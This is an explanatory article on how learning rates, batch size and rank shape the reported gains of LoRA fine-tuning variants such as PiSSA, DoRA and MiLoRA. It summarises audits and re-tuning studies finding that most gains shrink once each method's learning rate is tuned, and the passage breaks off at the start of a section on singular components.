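# Learning rates and reported gains in language-model fine-tuning: which improvements survive tuning

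## Learning rates and how a fine-tuning gain is measured

Fine-tuning is the further training of a language model that has already gained general abilities from a very large body of text (pretraining). It uses a much smaller set of examples to train the model to follow instructions, solve mathematics problems or write code. Both stages change the model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine its output. The learning rate scales each change. The model learns little from the new examples if the rate is too small, while too large a rate makes training unstable and can ruin the model.

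Papers that introduce a fine-tuning method usually include a table in which it scores higher than an older one. This comparison can mislead when both methods ran at the same learning rate, because different methods work best at different rates. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Primer*, a guide to the company's fine-tuning service, describes a common mistake that people make when they switch from full fine-tuning to LoRA, a method that uses fewer computing resources. LoRA typically needs a learning rate about ten times higher, but they keep the old rate and conclude that LoRA works poorly. Their runs finish without errors, and only more runs at other rates would expose the mistake.

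### Full fine-tuning and LoRA

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers. The training program computes a loss, which is higher when the model gives the example answer a lower probability, and adjusts the weights to reduce it. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (Rofin, Varre and Flammarion, 2026) describes SFT as a common first stage after pretraining, often followed by reinforcement learning.

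In full fine-tuning, all of the model's weights may change. LoRA (low-rank adaptation) freezes them and trains a small addition to each chosen weight matrix. Thinking Machines' *LoRA Without Regret*, a set of experiments from 2025, gives the standard form:

W′ = W + (α/r)BA

W is an original weight matrix with m rows and n columns, and W′ is the matrix that the fine-tuned model uses in its place. B has m rows and r columns, A has r rows and n columns, and training changes only A and B. The user chooses the scaling factor α and the rank r, setting r far below m and n. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, full fine-tuning trains about 16.8 million weights, while LoRA at rank 16 trains 131,072, less than 1% as many. A usually starts with small random values and B with zeros, so BA is zero and training begins exactly at the original model. Many later methods, known as LoRA variants, change these starting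 values, the structure or the update rule.

### From gradient to step

Plain gradient descent changes the weights by the rule

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − ηgₜ

where θₜ stands for all trainable weights after t updates, η is the learning rate and gₜ is the gradient, the list of slopes that tells how fast the loss would rise if each weight increased. The minus sign moves every weight in the direction that lowers the loss. The step is proportional to the gradient, so a method that produces gradients twice as large takes steps twice as large at the same η.

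Developers of large models mostly use the update rule Adam (Kingma and Ba, 2014) or its descendant AdamW. Adam keeps two running averages for each weight, one of recent gradients and one of their squares. It divides the first average by the square root of the second and multiplies the result by the learning rate, η. The ratio rarely goes far beyond 1 in magnitude, so a weight moves by at most roughly η per update. Multiplying all gradients by 100 leaves the step unchanged. Adam's learning rate therefore roughly limits how far a weight moves, whereas in plain gradient descent that distance also depends on the size of the gradient, so a learning rate chosen for one method does not carry over to the other.

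Even with Adam, the same η can have different effects in different fine-tuning methods. In LoRA, η limits how far the entries of A and B move, but the model responds to the change in (α/r)BA. Chen, Villar and Hayou (2026), in *Learning Rate Scaling across LoRA Ranks and Transfer to Full Finetuning*, analyzed this for a simplified Adam that uses only the sign of each gradient. When A starts random and B starts at zero, the dominant part of the change in the layer's output per update grows as η²·s·r·n, where s is the multiplier α/r and n is the layer's width. To hold that change constant, η must shrink as 1/√(s·r·n). Quadrupling the rank therefore halves the best learning rate if s is fixed at 1, but doesn't affect it if s equals 1/r. If B starts random and A starts at zero, with s at 1, the best rate does not depend on rank and matches the best rate for full fine-tuning. Their sweeps (sets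 of runs that differ only in the learning rate and rank) on a Llama model with 1 billion weights followed this pattern.

LoRA's scaling factor α resembles a second learning rate, but it can also affect how low the loss gets when the learning rate η is tuned. In the sweeps reported in *The Hidden Power of Scaling Factor in LoRA Optimization* (2026), a larger α lowered both the best η and the loss that LoRA reached at that η. Searching over η alone, with α copied from existing code, may therefore miss a lower loss that LoRA could reach.

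### Batch size, schedule, warmup and epochs

The batch size is the number of training examples used for each weight update. A larger batch averages out more of the noise in the gradient and leaves fewer updates per pass through the data. A pass through 100,000 examples takes 6,250 updates at batch size 16 and about 780 at batch size 128. Both effects usually raise the best learning rate. *How to Set the Batch Size for Large-Scale Pre-training?* (2026) reviews two theoretical rules for how much it rises. At small batch sizes, the best rate grows in proportion to the batch size for stochastic gradient descent (plain gradient descent on random batches) and in proportion to its square root for Adam.

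Measurements fit these rules only loosely. In *Small Batch Size Training for Language Models* (2025), the best Adam learning rate for a 30-million-weight model rose only about threefold as the batch size went from 1 to 1,024, where the square-root rule predicts a factor of 32. *The Best Optimizer Depends on Batch Size* (2026) searched over 216 scaling rules for language-model training and found different best rules at different batch sizes. In *Unveiling the Secret Recipe*, Pareja, Nayak and colleagues (2024) got their best SFT results from large batches with low learning rates, which fits poorly with both rules. A scaling rule can suggest where to start searching for a learning rate, but the search is still necessary.

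The single learning rate that a paper reports is usually the peak of a schedule. In most training programs, the rate climbs from near zero over the first updates (warmup), then stays constant or decays. An epoch is one pass through the training data, so more epochs mean more updates, each at the rate the schedule sets.

A reported learning rate may give little information on its own. Pareja and colleagues compared two recipes that both list a rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵. TULU, a widely copied recipe, uses batches of 128 examples, 3 epochs, a short warmup and a linear decay to the end of training. LAB uses batches of 3,840 or more, 10 epochs and a constant rate after 25 warmup steps. On 300,000 examples, TULU makes about 7,000 updates and LAB about 780. The decay roughly halves TULU's average rate, but the sum of its learning rates over all updates is still more than four times LAB's. With Adam, that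 sum is a rough upper limit on how far any weight can move. The schedule itself seems to matter less, since Pareja and colleagues found that leaving out warmup and decay did not hurt the final model.

LoRA also has an implicit learning-rate schedule. While the matrix B is near zero, changes to the matrix A hardly affect the model, and the effective learning rate rises as B grows. Thinking Machines infers that short runs need a higher learning rate than long ones, based on preliminary evidence from runs of around 100 steps.

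### Gains, and two ways to compare methods

Papers use "gain" for two quantities. A gain over the starting model is the score after training minus the score before it. A gain over a baseline is the new method's score minus an older method's score when both use the same training data. Suppose a model answers 5% of test questions correctly before fine-tuning, 20% after LoRA and 21% after a LoRA variant. The variant's gain over the starting model is 16 points, and its gain over LoRA is 1 point, or 5% if the paper reports relative improvement. Claims that a method is better depend on the gain over a baseline, which is the quantity most affected by the choice of learning rate.

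A fixed-setting comparison runs all methods at the same learning rate and other settings. A tuned comparison runs each method at the best settings found in its own search. Readers can make both comparisons from the results in *Learning Rate Matters* (Lee, Ko and colleagues, 2026). Lee, Ko and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-3-1B, a small Google model, on mathematics problems with plain LoRA and with PiSSA, a variant that takes its starting values from the dominant components of the original weights. The accuracies below are averages over three runs at rank 128 and batch size 64.

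| Learning rate | LoRA | PiSSA |
|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 9.1% | 13.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 17.5% | 20.7% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.5% | 19.1% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻³ | 19.8% | 15.5% |

When both methods use a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, PiSSA beats LoRA by 4.6 points, but at 1.1 × 10⁻³ LoRA leads by 4.3. When each method uses the best of twelve learning rates, PiSSA leads by 0.2 points, which is less than the variation of about 0.8 points between repeated runs of either method.

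Each fixed-setting result is correct for its own learning rate, but it doesn't show that PiSSA or LoRA is better in general, since users of either method can change the rate. Fixed-setting comparisons can still help someone who can do only one run and wants to know which method does well at a common default, or which is less sensitive to a poor choice. That is a claim about convenience, and papers seldom present it as one. Tuned comparisons have a weakness too, because their outcome depends on how wide each search was and on luck in picking the best of several noisy runs.

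### Why a best learning rate exists

The simplest model of training has one weight w and the loss ½λw², a parabola with its minimum at zero. The number λ is the curvature: the larger it is, the steeper the walls. The gradient is λw, so one update of gradient descent gives

w − ηλw = (1 − ηλ)w

Every update multiplies w by the same factor, 1 − ηλ. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) explain in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that w shrinks toward the minimum when this factor lies between −1 and 1, which requires η to be below 2/λ. Above 2/λ, each update overshoots the minimum and lands farther away on the other side, so the loss grows exponentially. The best rate is 1/λ, where the factor is zero and a single update reaches the minimum. Below 1/λ, w moves slowly but steadily toward the minimum, and between 1/λ and 2/λ it jumps from side to side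 as it shrinks.

Suppose two methods differ only in curvature, with λ = 1 for method A and λ = 10 for method B. Both start at w = 1 and take 10 steps.

| Learning rate | Loss of A after 10 steps | Loss of B after 10 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.06 | 0 |
| 0.19 | 0.007 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 0 | diverges (about 6 × 10¹⁹) |

At η = 0.1, B's factor is 1 − 0.1 × 10 = 0, so B reaches zero loss at the first step. A's factor is 0.9, which leaves w at 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 0.35 and the loss at about 0.06. At η = 1, A reaches zero loss at the first step, while B's factor is −9 and its weight ends at about 3.5 billion. In the middle row, at η = 0.19, both methods are stable and A is far ahead, so the order can flip without any sign of divergence. Both methods reach zero loss in one step at their own best rates, but someone who tested only at 0.1 would report that B is better, and someone who tested only at 0.19 or 1 would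 report the opposite.

### Where real networks depart from the parabola

The equal finish in this example comes from having only one weight. With many weights, the curvature differs by direction, and the steepest direction sets the stability limit for all of them. Cohen and colleagues illustrate this with curvatures of 20 and 1, where the limit is 2/20 = 0.1. Gradient descent converges at η = 0.09 and diverges at 0.11, although the flat direction alone would converge at any rate below 2. At the best compromise, about 0.095, the error still shrinks by less than 10% per step. A method whose curvatures were 20 and 10 could cut it by two thirds per step. Tuning the learning rate can make up for differences in the overall scale of the curvature, but not for differences in how it varies between directions, which is one reason one method can still be better than another after both are tuned.

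Curvature also changes during training, partly because of the learning rate. Cohen and colleagues trained small image classifiers with gradient descent on the whole training set at once, and tracked the largest curvature. It kept rising until it reached 2/η. On a parabola, training would diverge beyond that value, but here the curvature hovered near it while the loss fluctuated and still fell over longer stretches. In one network trained with very small steps, the curvature rose from 6.3 to more than 2,200. Rates low enough to keep the curvature below the limit throughout were slow. In one case, such a rate needed 3,700 updates, while a larger one needed 1,000. According to *Why Warmup the Learning Rate?* (2024), warmup also affects curvature, because raising the rate gradually moves training into flatter regions where a higher peak rate can be used. So curvature at the start of training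 is a useful clue to the best learning rate (it helps to explain why some LoRA variants need lower rates than others), but no formula gives the best rate from the curvature.

There is less evidence for language models. Adam rescales each direction, which changes the limit. In *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature*, Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues (2026) derive a threshold for the rescaled curvature under Adam. At a common momentum setting of 0.9, it is about 19 times the threshold for plain gradient descent. They also tested how far a model could move along its current update before the loss rose, and found rising curvature in pretraining checkpoints of the 7-billion-weight version of OLMo-2, an open model. Rofin and colleagues see consistent evidence, but no definitive proof, that language models follow the pattern of the small classifiers.

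The parabola also leaves out the difference between training loss and the score that people care about. Rofin and colleagues fine-tuned four models of about 1 billion weights at several learning rates. At equal training loss, the models trained at higher rates had lost more of their general abilities. Kalra and colleagues found that scores on grade-school mathematics improved when the learning rate was high enough to move the model out of the region that pretraining had found, while scores on a broad exam of general knowledge were better when the model stayed inside it. The best learning rate for one method on one model can therefore depend on which test the experimenter uses to choose it.

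## Nine LoRA variants tested again against plain LoRA

The developers of some LoRA variants reported very large gains over plain LoRA. PiSSA's developers reported about 10% higher accuracy with Llama models on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school mathematics problems. DoRA's developers reported a gain of 37.2% on commonsense questions, and LoFT's developers reported a further 40.0% over DoRA in the same evaluation. Lee and colleagues quote these figures without giving the ranks or baseline scores, and do not say whether the gains are percentage points or relative improvements, so the figures cannot simply be added up. If both commonsense gains were percentage points measured at one setting, plain LoRA would have scored below 23%.

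None of the three papers gave plain LoRA a proper learning-rate search by the standard that Lee and colleagues applied in their ICML 2026 study, which examined how common this problem is. They then ran nine variants and plain LoRA again, with a separate sweep for each, and found that all ten methods had peak scores within 1–2% of each other.

### An audit of 64 papers

The audit covers 54 papers from major conferences and journals, plus ten widely cited or recent preprints. All propose a way to improve fine-tuning and use plain LoRA as a baseline. Lee and colleagues counted the learning rate as tuned only if a paper tested plain LoRA at three or more learning rates, so a paper that tuned its own method but copied LoRA's settings did not qualify.

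By this count, 46 papers used a fixed learning rate and 18 tuned it. Two papers tuned the batch size. Only the FourierFT paper varied the learning rate, the batch size and the rank. More than half of the papers compared several ranks, mostly at one learning rate, even though LoRA's best learning rate can change with rank. Of the nine variants that Lee and colleagues then tested, only Init[AB] came from a paper that met the standard.

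"Fixed" includes a few papers that tested two learning rates. LoRA-GA's developers, for example, tested 1 × 10⁻⁵ and 5 × 10⁻⁵ on Llama-2-7B. In the later sweeps on that model, LoRA's best rate for mathematics was always at least 2 × 10⁻⁴.

The audit's criterion was lenient in that tuning on a single model and task was enough to qualify, but papers that reported tuning only on small models of an older type counted as untuned. The audit also misses searches that researchers ran but did not report. Even among the 18 papers counted as tuned, many give only the best score, so a reader cannot check whether the search was wide enough for each method.

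### What the nine variants change

Five of the nine variants change only the starting values of LoRA's two trained matrices, A and B. PiSSA and MiLoRA both use the singular value decomposition, which writes a matrix as a sum of simple pieces ordered by size. PiSSA sets the starting product BA to the sum of the r largest pieces of the original weight matrix W, while MiLoRA uses the r smallest. Both were reported to give better results than LoRA. OLoRA uses the QR factorization, which splits W into a matrix with perpendicular columns of unit length and a triangular matrix. Init[AB] fills both A and B with random values. LoRA-GA computes the gradient for all of W on a sample of the training data and takes its starting directions from that gradient, so that the first update resembles one of full fine-tuning.

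In all five, BA is no longer zero at the start, which would alter the model before any training. The methods correct for this by subtracting the starting product from the frozen weights:

W′ = (W − B₀A₀) + BA

Here B₀ and A₀ are the starting values, and the scaling factor is 1. Training starts from the original model, as in plain LoRA, but A and B start from different values, so the same learning rate can have a different effect.

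DoRA, GraLoRA and RandLoRA change LoRA's structure. DoRA divides each column of W + BA by its length and multiplies it by a trained number, so the model can learn the size of a column separately from its direction. GraLoRA cuts the weight matrix into a grid of k by k blocks, each with its own pair of small matrices of rank r/k. The number of trained weights stays the same, but the rank of the whole update can reach kr. RandLoRA combines many fixed random matrices and trains only the numbers that scale them, so the update can have full rank with few trained weights.

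LoFT changes the optimizer. Suppose G is the gradient for the full matrix W. Plain gradient descent on W would subtract ηG. When LoRA updates both of its matrices at once, with scaling factor 1, the product changes from BA to

BA − η(BBᵀG + GAᵀA) + η²GAᵀBᵀG

The last term has no counterpart in full fine-tuning, and the middle term distorts G according to the current sizes of A and B. LoFT removes the last term by updating one matrix at a time and removes the distortion by rescaling the gradients. It also adjusts Adam's running averages as the matrices change.

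Any of these changes might let a model learn something that plain LoRA cannot, but most also change how far the model's weights move at a given learning rate. An experiment that uses the same learning rate for every method cannot separate the two effects.

### Separate sweeps for ten methods

Lee and colleagues used the models Qwen3-0.6B, Gemma-3-1B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-2-13B. The last part of each name gives the number of weights in billions. For mathematics, they trained on 100,000 examples and tested on GSM8K and the harder MATH benchmark. For code, they trained on 104,000 examples and tested on HumanEval and MBPP, two sets of short Python problems. They also ran smaller comparisons on commonsense questions and instruction following.

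The learning-rate grid had four values per order of magnitude and covered roughly three orders of magnitude, with the range set for each model and task. Batch sizes went from 16 to 512 and ranks from 4 to 256, though not in every combination. All methods used the same other settings, including AdamW, a cosine decay, a scaling factor of 1 and, in most runs, one pass through the data. These choices mostly follow PiSSA's original setup. DoRA, MiLoRA and Init[AB] originally used a linear decay, so the shared setup may suit PiSSA slightly better.

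Only Qwen (mathematics) and Gemma (commonsense) were tested with all ten methods. The other main comparisons include plain LoRA, PiSSA, MiLoRA, Init[AB] and DoRA. The Qwen and Gemma results are averages over three seeds, while each Llama result comes from a single run. The table gives the gap between the best and worst method at rank 128, after tuning.

| Model and task | Methods | Gap in points |
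|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B, mathematics | 10 | 0.84 |
| Gemma-3-1B, mathematics | 5 | 0.52 |
| Llama-2-7B, mathematics | 5 | 0.43 |
| Llama-2-7B, code | 5 | 1.75 |
| Llama-2-13B, mathematics | 5 | 1.81 |

Plain LoRA was often in the middle or near the top, so these gaps do not show how far the variants beat it. On Qwen it reached 49.6%, slightly above DoRA, PiSSA, Init[AB] and MiLoRA. On Llama-2-13B, the best variant beat LoRA by 0.61 points, so most of the 1.81-point gap comes from a variant that did worse than LoRA.

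The code result is less favorable to LoRA. At batch size 128, all four variants beat it, and Init[AB] led it by 1.75 points. LoRA did better at batch size 16, and the lead shrinks to 0.88 points when each method uses its better batch size. For mathematics on the same model, LoRA was the best method at batch size 128, but Init[AB] leads by 0.81 points when each method uses its better batch size. Differences of this size are hard to interpret with one run per setting, but they do show that a gap of 0.43 points is no more exact than one of 0.9.

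The two smaller comparisons add little evidence about which method trains better. On commonsense questions, with Gemma at rank 4, all ten methods peaked at about 37%. Guessing would score roughly 35%, since each question offers two to four answers, so even a much better method might not have stood out. The instruction-following comparison included only LoRA, which peaked at 28.2%, and DoRA, which peaked at 27.4%. Both scored between 26% and 29% over a more than 300-fold range of learning rates, so this task responds too weakly to training to be a good test of the methods.

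### PiSSA's lead as a shift in learning rate

On mathematics with Gemma, PiSSA's lead over LoRA shrinks from 4.6 points at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ to 0.2 after tuning. In the full sweep at batch size 64, LoRA needs a learning rate 3.2 times higher to get almost the same scores as PiSSA up to the peak, which explains the larger lead at 2 × 10⁻⁵.

| PiSSA's learning rate | PiSSA | LoRA at the same rate | LoRA at 3.2 times the rate |
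|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ | 11.1% | 6.9% | 10.8% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 13.7% | 9.1% | 13.2% |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ | 15.6% | 10.8% | 15.7% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 18.1% | 13.2% | 17.5% |
| 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ | 19.5% | 15.7% | 19.7% |
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.7% | 17.5% | 20.5% |
| 3.6 × 10⁻⁴ | 20.6% | 19.7% | 19.8% |
| 6.3 × 10⁻⁴ | 19.1% | 20.5% | 13.3% |

In the first six rows, the second and fourth columns differ by at most 0.6 points. Over that range, switching from LoRA to PiSSA has about the same effect as raising LoRA's learning rate. The two methods diverge only beyond the peak, where PiSSA's accuracy falls more slowly.

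The learning rate also changes the ranking of the other variants. At 2 × 10⁻⁵, MiLoRA is second with 11.3%, and DoRA and Init[AB] are level with LoRA at about 9%. At their best rates, Init[AB] leads with 21.0%, followed by DoRA, PiSSA and LoRA, and MiLoRA is last with 20.0%. Even Init[AB] beats LoRA by only 0.52 points. The standard error of that difference is roughly 0.5 points with three runs per method, so the lead could easily be due to chance.

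PiSSA's original claim was about Llama models, where the shift is large enough to produce a gain of similar size. On Llama-2-7B at rank 128 and batch size 128, PiSSA scored 29.8% and LoRA 22.7% at a learning rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵, a lead of 7.2 points. With each method at its best learning rate, LoRA rose 13 points to 35.7% and PiSSA scored 35.3%, which eliminated PiSSA's lead.

DoRA's claim is harder to explain this way. On Gemma, its scores at batch size 64 stay within 0.4 points of LoRA's at every learning rate, so no choice of rate there would produce a large gap. On Qwen, DoRA did better at very low rates, scoring 36.8% to LoRA's 21.5% at 2 × 10⁻⁶, but LoRA was 0.15 points ahead when both were tuned. Gaps of more than 30 points between the two methods appear in the sweeps only where one method's training collapsed. On code with Llama-2-7B at rank 8, for example, DoRA scored 32.6% and LoRA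 zero at the highest learning rate. A failed baseline is therefore a likely explanation if the reported 37.2% is a difference in points, but the new experiments can't confirm this because they don't repeat the original one.

Tuning the batch size could not replace tuning the learning rate. With the rate held at 2 × 10⁻⁵, PiSSA's best score on Gemma across three batch sizes was 16.1%. Tuning the rate at any one of those batch sizes raised the score to about 20.6%. The best rate also rose with the batch size, by a factor of 5.6 for LoRA and 3.2 for PiSSA between 16 and 128 examples. The square-root rule for Adam predicts a factor of 2.8. Even with the rate tuned, batches of 256 or more lowered the best score for LoRA and PiSSA, the two methods Lee and colleagues tested at those sizes.

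### Differences that depend on rank

On Gemma, the largest gap between tuned methods at any rank was 1.67 points for mathematics (rank 32) and 2.15 for code (rank 4). Lee and colleagues found that the order of the methods changes with rank. On mathematics, PiSSA trails LoRA by up to 1.67 points at ranks of 32 and below, matches it at rank 64, and leads by 0.33 at rank 256. MiLoRA tends to do better than LoRA at low ranks but not at high ones. Init[AB] has its largest leads at rank 128, with 0.52 points on mathematics and 1.26 on code. DoRA does best at rank 8, where it leads by 1.1 points on mathematics and 0.95 on code.

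PiSSA is also weak at low rank on Llama-2-7B. With learning rate and batch size both tuned, it trails LoRA on mathematics by 1.0 points at rank 8, 0.3 at rank 32 and 0.1 at rank 128. At rank 8, DoRA still leads LoRA by 0.7 points on mathematics, but it trails by 2.3 on code, where it was ahead on Gemma. So there is better evidence that PiSSA is weak at low rank than that DoRA is strong there.

Rank also changes the best learning rate. For plain LoRA on Gemma, rank 4 needed a rate 5.6 times higher than rank 256. The rule of Chen, Villar and Hayou for a scaling factor of 1 predicts a factor of 8, which falls between 5.6 and 10, two ratios the grid could have produced. Comparing ranks at a single learning rate therefore favors whichever rank that rate suits best. Lee and colleagues suggest that this partly explains why accuracy did not rise steadily with rank in the papers on DoRA, LoFT and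 GraLoRA. In their own sweeps, higher ranks generally gave better results for every method.

The amount of training mattered less. Lee and colleagues varied Gemma's mathematics training data from 5,000 to 395,000 examples and, in a separate test, trained for up to three epochs. The methods improved together, and the differences between them were mostly within the variation between repeated runs. LoRA's best learning rate with the smallest dataset was only 3.1 times its best rate with the largest.

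### Curvature and the best learning rate

A parabola's best learning rate is inversely proportional to its curvature. To see whether this helps explain why the best learning rate differs between LoRA variants, Lee and colleagues measured the curvature of the loss at the start of training. They estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss. This eigenvalue is the curvature in the direction where the loss curves most sharply. The full matrix is too large to write out, so they used the Lanczos algorithm, which estimates the eigenvalue from repeated products of the matrix with a vector. They made a separate estimate for each layer, using 500 training examples and taking derivatives only with respect to the entries of A and B.

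The table shows the results for Qwen at rank 128, measured on the query matrices, one of the groups of weights in each layer.

| Method | Curvature compared with LoRA | Best learning rate compared with LoRA |
|---|---|---|
| Init[AB] | about 2 times higher | 1.8 times lower |
| MiLoRA | about 2 times higher | 3.2 times lower |
| PiSSA | about 10 times higher | 10 times lower |
| OLoRA, LoRA-GA | up to 100 times higher | 18 times lower |

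Absolute curvature varies widely between layers, but the order of the methods is fairly stable. In layer 20, the values were 4.7 for LoRA, 53.8 for PiSSA and 297.3 for OLoRA. In layer 26, they were 0.2, 2.3 and 12.3.

The inverse rule works best for PiSSA on Qwen, where it fits almost exactly. OLoRA and LoRA-GA have up to 100 times LoRA's curvature but need a rate only 18 times lower. On Gemma and Llama-2-7B, PiSSA's curvature is again much higher than LoRA's, but its best rate for mathematics at rank 128 is only 1.8 to 3.2 times lower, depending on the batch size. Curvature measurements can predict which methods need a lower rate than LoRA, but only roughly how much lower. They can still save work, because an estimate for one layer takes about ten minutes on a single graphics card.

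PiSSA's behavior at high learning rates also conflicts with the simple theory. On a parabola, the method with the higher curvature diverges at a lower learning rate. Yet on Llama-2-7B at 1.1 × 10⁻³ and batch size 128, PiSSA still scored 27.8% on mathematics and 26.9% on code, while the other four methods each collapsed on at least one of the two tasks. Curvature changes during training, so a value from the first step may be a poor guide to later stability. The measurement was also of raw curvature, but training used AdamW, whose stability depends on the curvature after the optimizer rescales each direction.

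This analysis does not cover four of the nine variants: DoRA, GraLoRA, RandLoRA and LoFT. They change the structure or the optimizer, and some can start with the same curvature as plain LoRA and diverge from it only later. Lee and colleagues left them for future work, so curvature does not yet explain their best learning rates.

### Twenty variants on a larger model

A separate group, He, Ye and colleagues (2026), reached a similar conclusion a month earlier in *A Unified Study of LoRA Variants*, after more than 3,000 experiments with 20 variants. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on mathematics and code, RoBERTa (a small model for analyzing text) on the nine language tasks of the GLUE benchmark, and an image model on seven classification tasks. Most runs used rank 8, so the study mainly covers the low end of the ranks that Lee and colleagues examined. They tested each method at seven to ten learning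 rates, with one seed.

At the lowest learning rate, 1 × 10⁻⁶, LoRA-GA scored 64.1% on GSM8K and plain LoRA scored 52.8%. With each method at its best rate, LoRA led by 3.5 points. In the table of peak scores, only a few variants beat LoRA on either of the two text-generation benchmarks. For GLUE and images, the table lists only the best variant.

| Benchmark | Plain LoRA | Variants above it |
|---|---|---|
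| GSM8K | 75.51 | LoRA+ 75.59, RandLoRA 75.59 |
| HumanEval | 48.17 | RandLoRA 50.30, RaSA 49.31 |
| GLUE average | 79.66 | RaSA 81.37 |
| Image average | 90.75 | DenseLoRA 91.19 |

LoRA+ gives matrix B a higher learning rate than matrix A, 16 times higher in this study. RaSA shares part of the trained matrices across layers, which raises the rank without adding many weights. DenseLoRA reaches a much higher rank with a similar number of trained weights.

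The lead of LoRA+ and RandLoRA on GSM8K amounts to one of the benchmark's 1,319 test questions. It would have looked larger at a shared rate. At 1 × 10⁻⁴, where LoRA+ peaks, plain LoRA scores 73.16, which is 2.4 points lower. (The main text of the study gives 1 × 10⁻⁴ as LoRA's best rate too, but its detailed results place the peak at 5 × 10⁻⁴.)

RandLoRA's lead of 2.1 points on HumanEval is the largest on either text-generation benchmark. But HumanEval has only about 160 problems, and averaging eight evaluations of each model, as He and colleagues did, does not remove the variation between training runs. In a speed test, RandLoRA took 13.4 hours and 41 gigabytes of memory, compared with 4.7 hours and 30 gigabytes for plain LoRA. DoRA took 9.3 hours and 53 gigabytes, and did not beat plain LoRA on either GSM8K or HumanEval.

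He and colleagues regard RaSA's result on GLUE as the one clear improvement there, but it depends on how the scores are averaged. More than half of the 1.7-point lead comes from WNLI, a very small task on which RaSA scored 56.34, the same score as many models whose training had collapsed. Without WNLI, the lead falls to 0.9 points. The averages also use one learning rate for all tasks, and LoRA's training failed on one large task at 5 × 10⁻⁴, the rate that gave the best results on several other tasks. When each method uses its best rate for each of the eight remaining tasks, LoRA averages 85.1 and RaSA 84.9. RaSA may therefore be useful because one learning rate works well for many tasks, rather than because its best scores are higher.

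A shared learning rate can also make a variant look worse than it is. HiRA, which multiplies the original weights by the low-rank update, scored 7.4% on GSM8K at 1 × 10⁻⁵, where LoRA scored 64.4%. At 1 × 10⁻³ both scored 72.1%. HiRA, AdaLoRA and DeLoRA all restrict the update in ways that slow learning. According to He and colleagues, they need rates 10 to 1,000 times higher than LoRA's to do about as well. Most of the original papers on such methods do not mention this.

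On GSM8K, the learning-rate search may have stopped too low for six variants (HiRA, RaSA, AdaLoRA, DenseLoRA, DeLoRA and MoSLoRA), which all scored best at 1 × 10⁻³, the highest rate tested. LoRA's peak may also be partly luck. Its scores at the four highest rates were 73.2, 72.9, 75.5 and 72.1, and a smooth curve would not dip before its maximum. With only one seed, it is impossible to tell how close a second run would come to 75.5.

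In a smaller test at rank 128, plain LoRA with a scaling factor of 2 scored 76.6 on GSM8K, the highest of the five methods in the results table. RsLoRA, which changes how the scaling factor depends on rank, scored 0.3 points higher than plain LoRA on HumanEval.

He and colleagues attribute the early lead of variants such as LoRA-GA to larger gradients, about 100 times LoRA's at the start. Since AdamW largely cancels the overall size of the gradient, the starting values of A and B may be the more direct cause. A small training step changes the product BA by roughly

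ΔB·A + B·ΔA

where ΔA and ΔB are the changes to the two matrices. In plain LoRA, B starts at zero and the second term is missing at first. A variant that starts with larger entries in both matrices gets a larger change in the model from the same step, and a higher learning rate gives plain LoRA much the same benefit.

### Gains that may be real

LoRA-One is the strongest counterexample that Lee and colleagues mention. Like LoRA-GA, it takes its starting values from the gradient of the full weight matrix, but it uses the gradient's most important directions for both A and B and scales them differently. Its developers tuned the learning rate and batch size for both LoRA-One and plain LoRA, and reported an improvement of about 2% on Llama. The usual objection to LoRA variants, that plain LoRA was poorly tuned, therefore does not apply to this result. Lee and colleagues did not test LoRA-One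 themselves.

He and colleagues found no such gain from LoRA-One on text generation. It peaked at 74.7 on GSM8K and 47.8 on HumanEval, below plain LoRA by 0.8 and 0.4 points. It was 0.15 points ahead on images and 0.5 ahead on GLUE, where the lead again depends on WNLI. The original experiments used Llama-2-7B, while He and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B at rank 8 with a single seed, so this is not a direct replication. A true gain of 2% could be specific to the original model and settings, or one noisy run could have hidden it. Repeated runs on the original model would settle the question more directly than another comparison on a new model.

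When learning rate and batch size were tuned, Init[AB] beat LoRA by about 0.5 to 1.3 points on both mathematics and code across Gemma and Llama-2-7B at rank 128. Because the leads are all in the same direction, chance is a less convincing explanation for them together than for any one alone. At rank 8 on Llama-2-7B, however, Init[AB] was 0.4 points ahead on mathematics and 0.5 behind on code. At most, the evidence suggests a gain of about one point at some ranks.

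Both studies measure mainly accuracy on standard benchmarks. A variant could match LoRA on these and still be better at something else, such as preserving what the model knew before fine-tuning, one of MiLoRA's aims. Lee and colleagues also kept the schedule, the warmup and the choice of adapted layers constant, and tuning these separately for each method might favor some variants.

The largest model in either study has 13 billion weights, and only two of the four models that Lee and colleagues used belong to recent families. Several of the original papers, including PiSSA's, tested models with up to 70 billion weights. The shift in learning rate may well appear at that size too, but neither study ran learning-rate sweeps on models that large.

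## PiSSA and MiLoRA: opposite designs, both reported as better

PiSSA and MiLoRA train opposite parts of a model's weights, and each one's developers reported that it beat both plain LoRA and the other. Both teams fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on examples from MetaMathQA, a set of 395,000 training examples derived from the GSM8K and MATH benchmarks, and tested it on both benchmarks. Meng, Wang and Zhang (2024), in *PiSSA*, trained on 100,000 of the examples and reported 53.1% on GSM8K for PiSSA and 42.3% for LoRA. Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *MiLoRA*, trained on all of them and reported 63.5% for MiLoRA, 60.6% for LoRA and 58.2% for PiSSA. PiSSA was 10.8 points above LoRA in the first paper and 2.4 points below it in the second.

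### Strong and weak components

Any weight matrix W is a sum of singular components σᵢuᵢvᵢᵀ. Each component maps one direction in the layer's input, vᵢ, to one direction in its output, uᵢ, and the singular value σᵢ is the component's strength.

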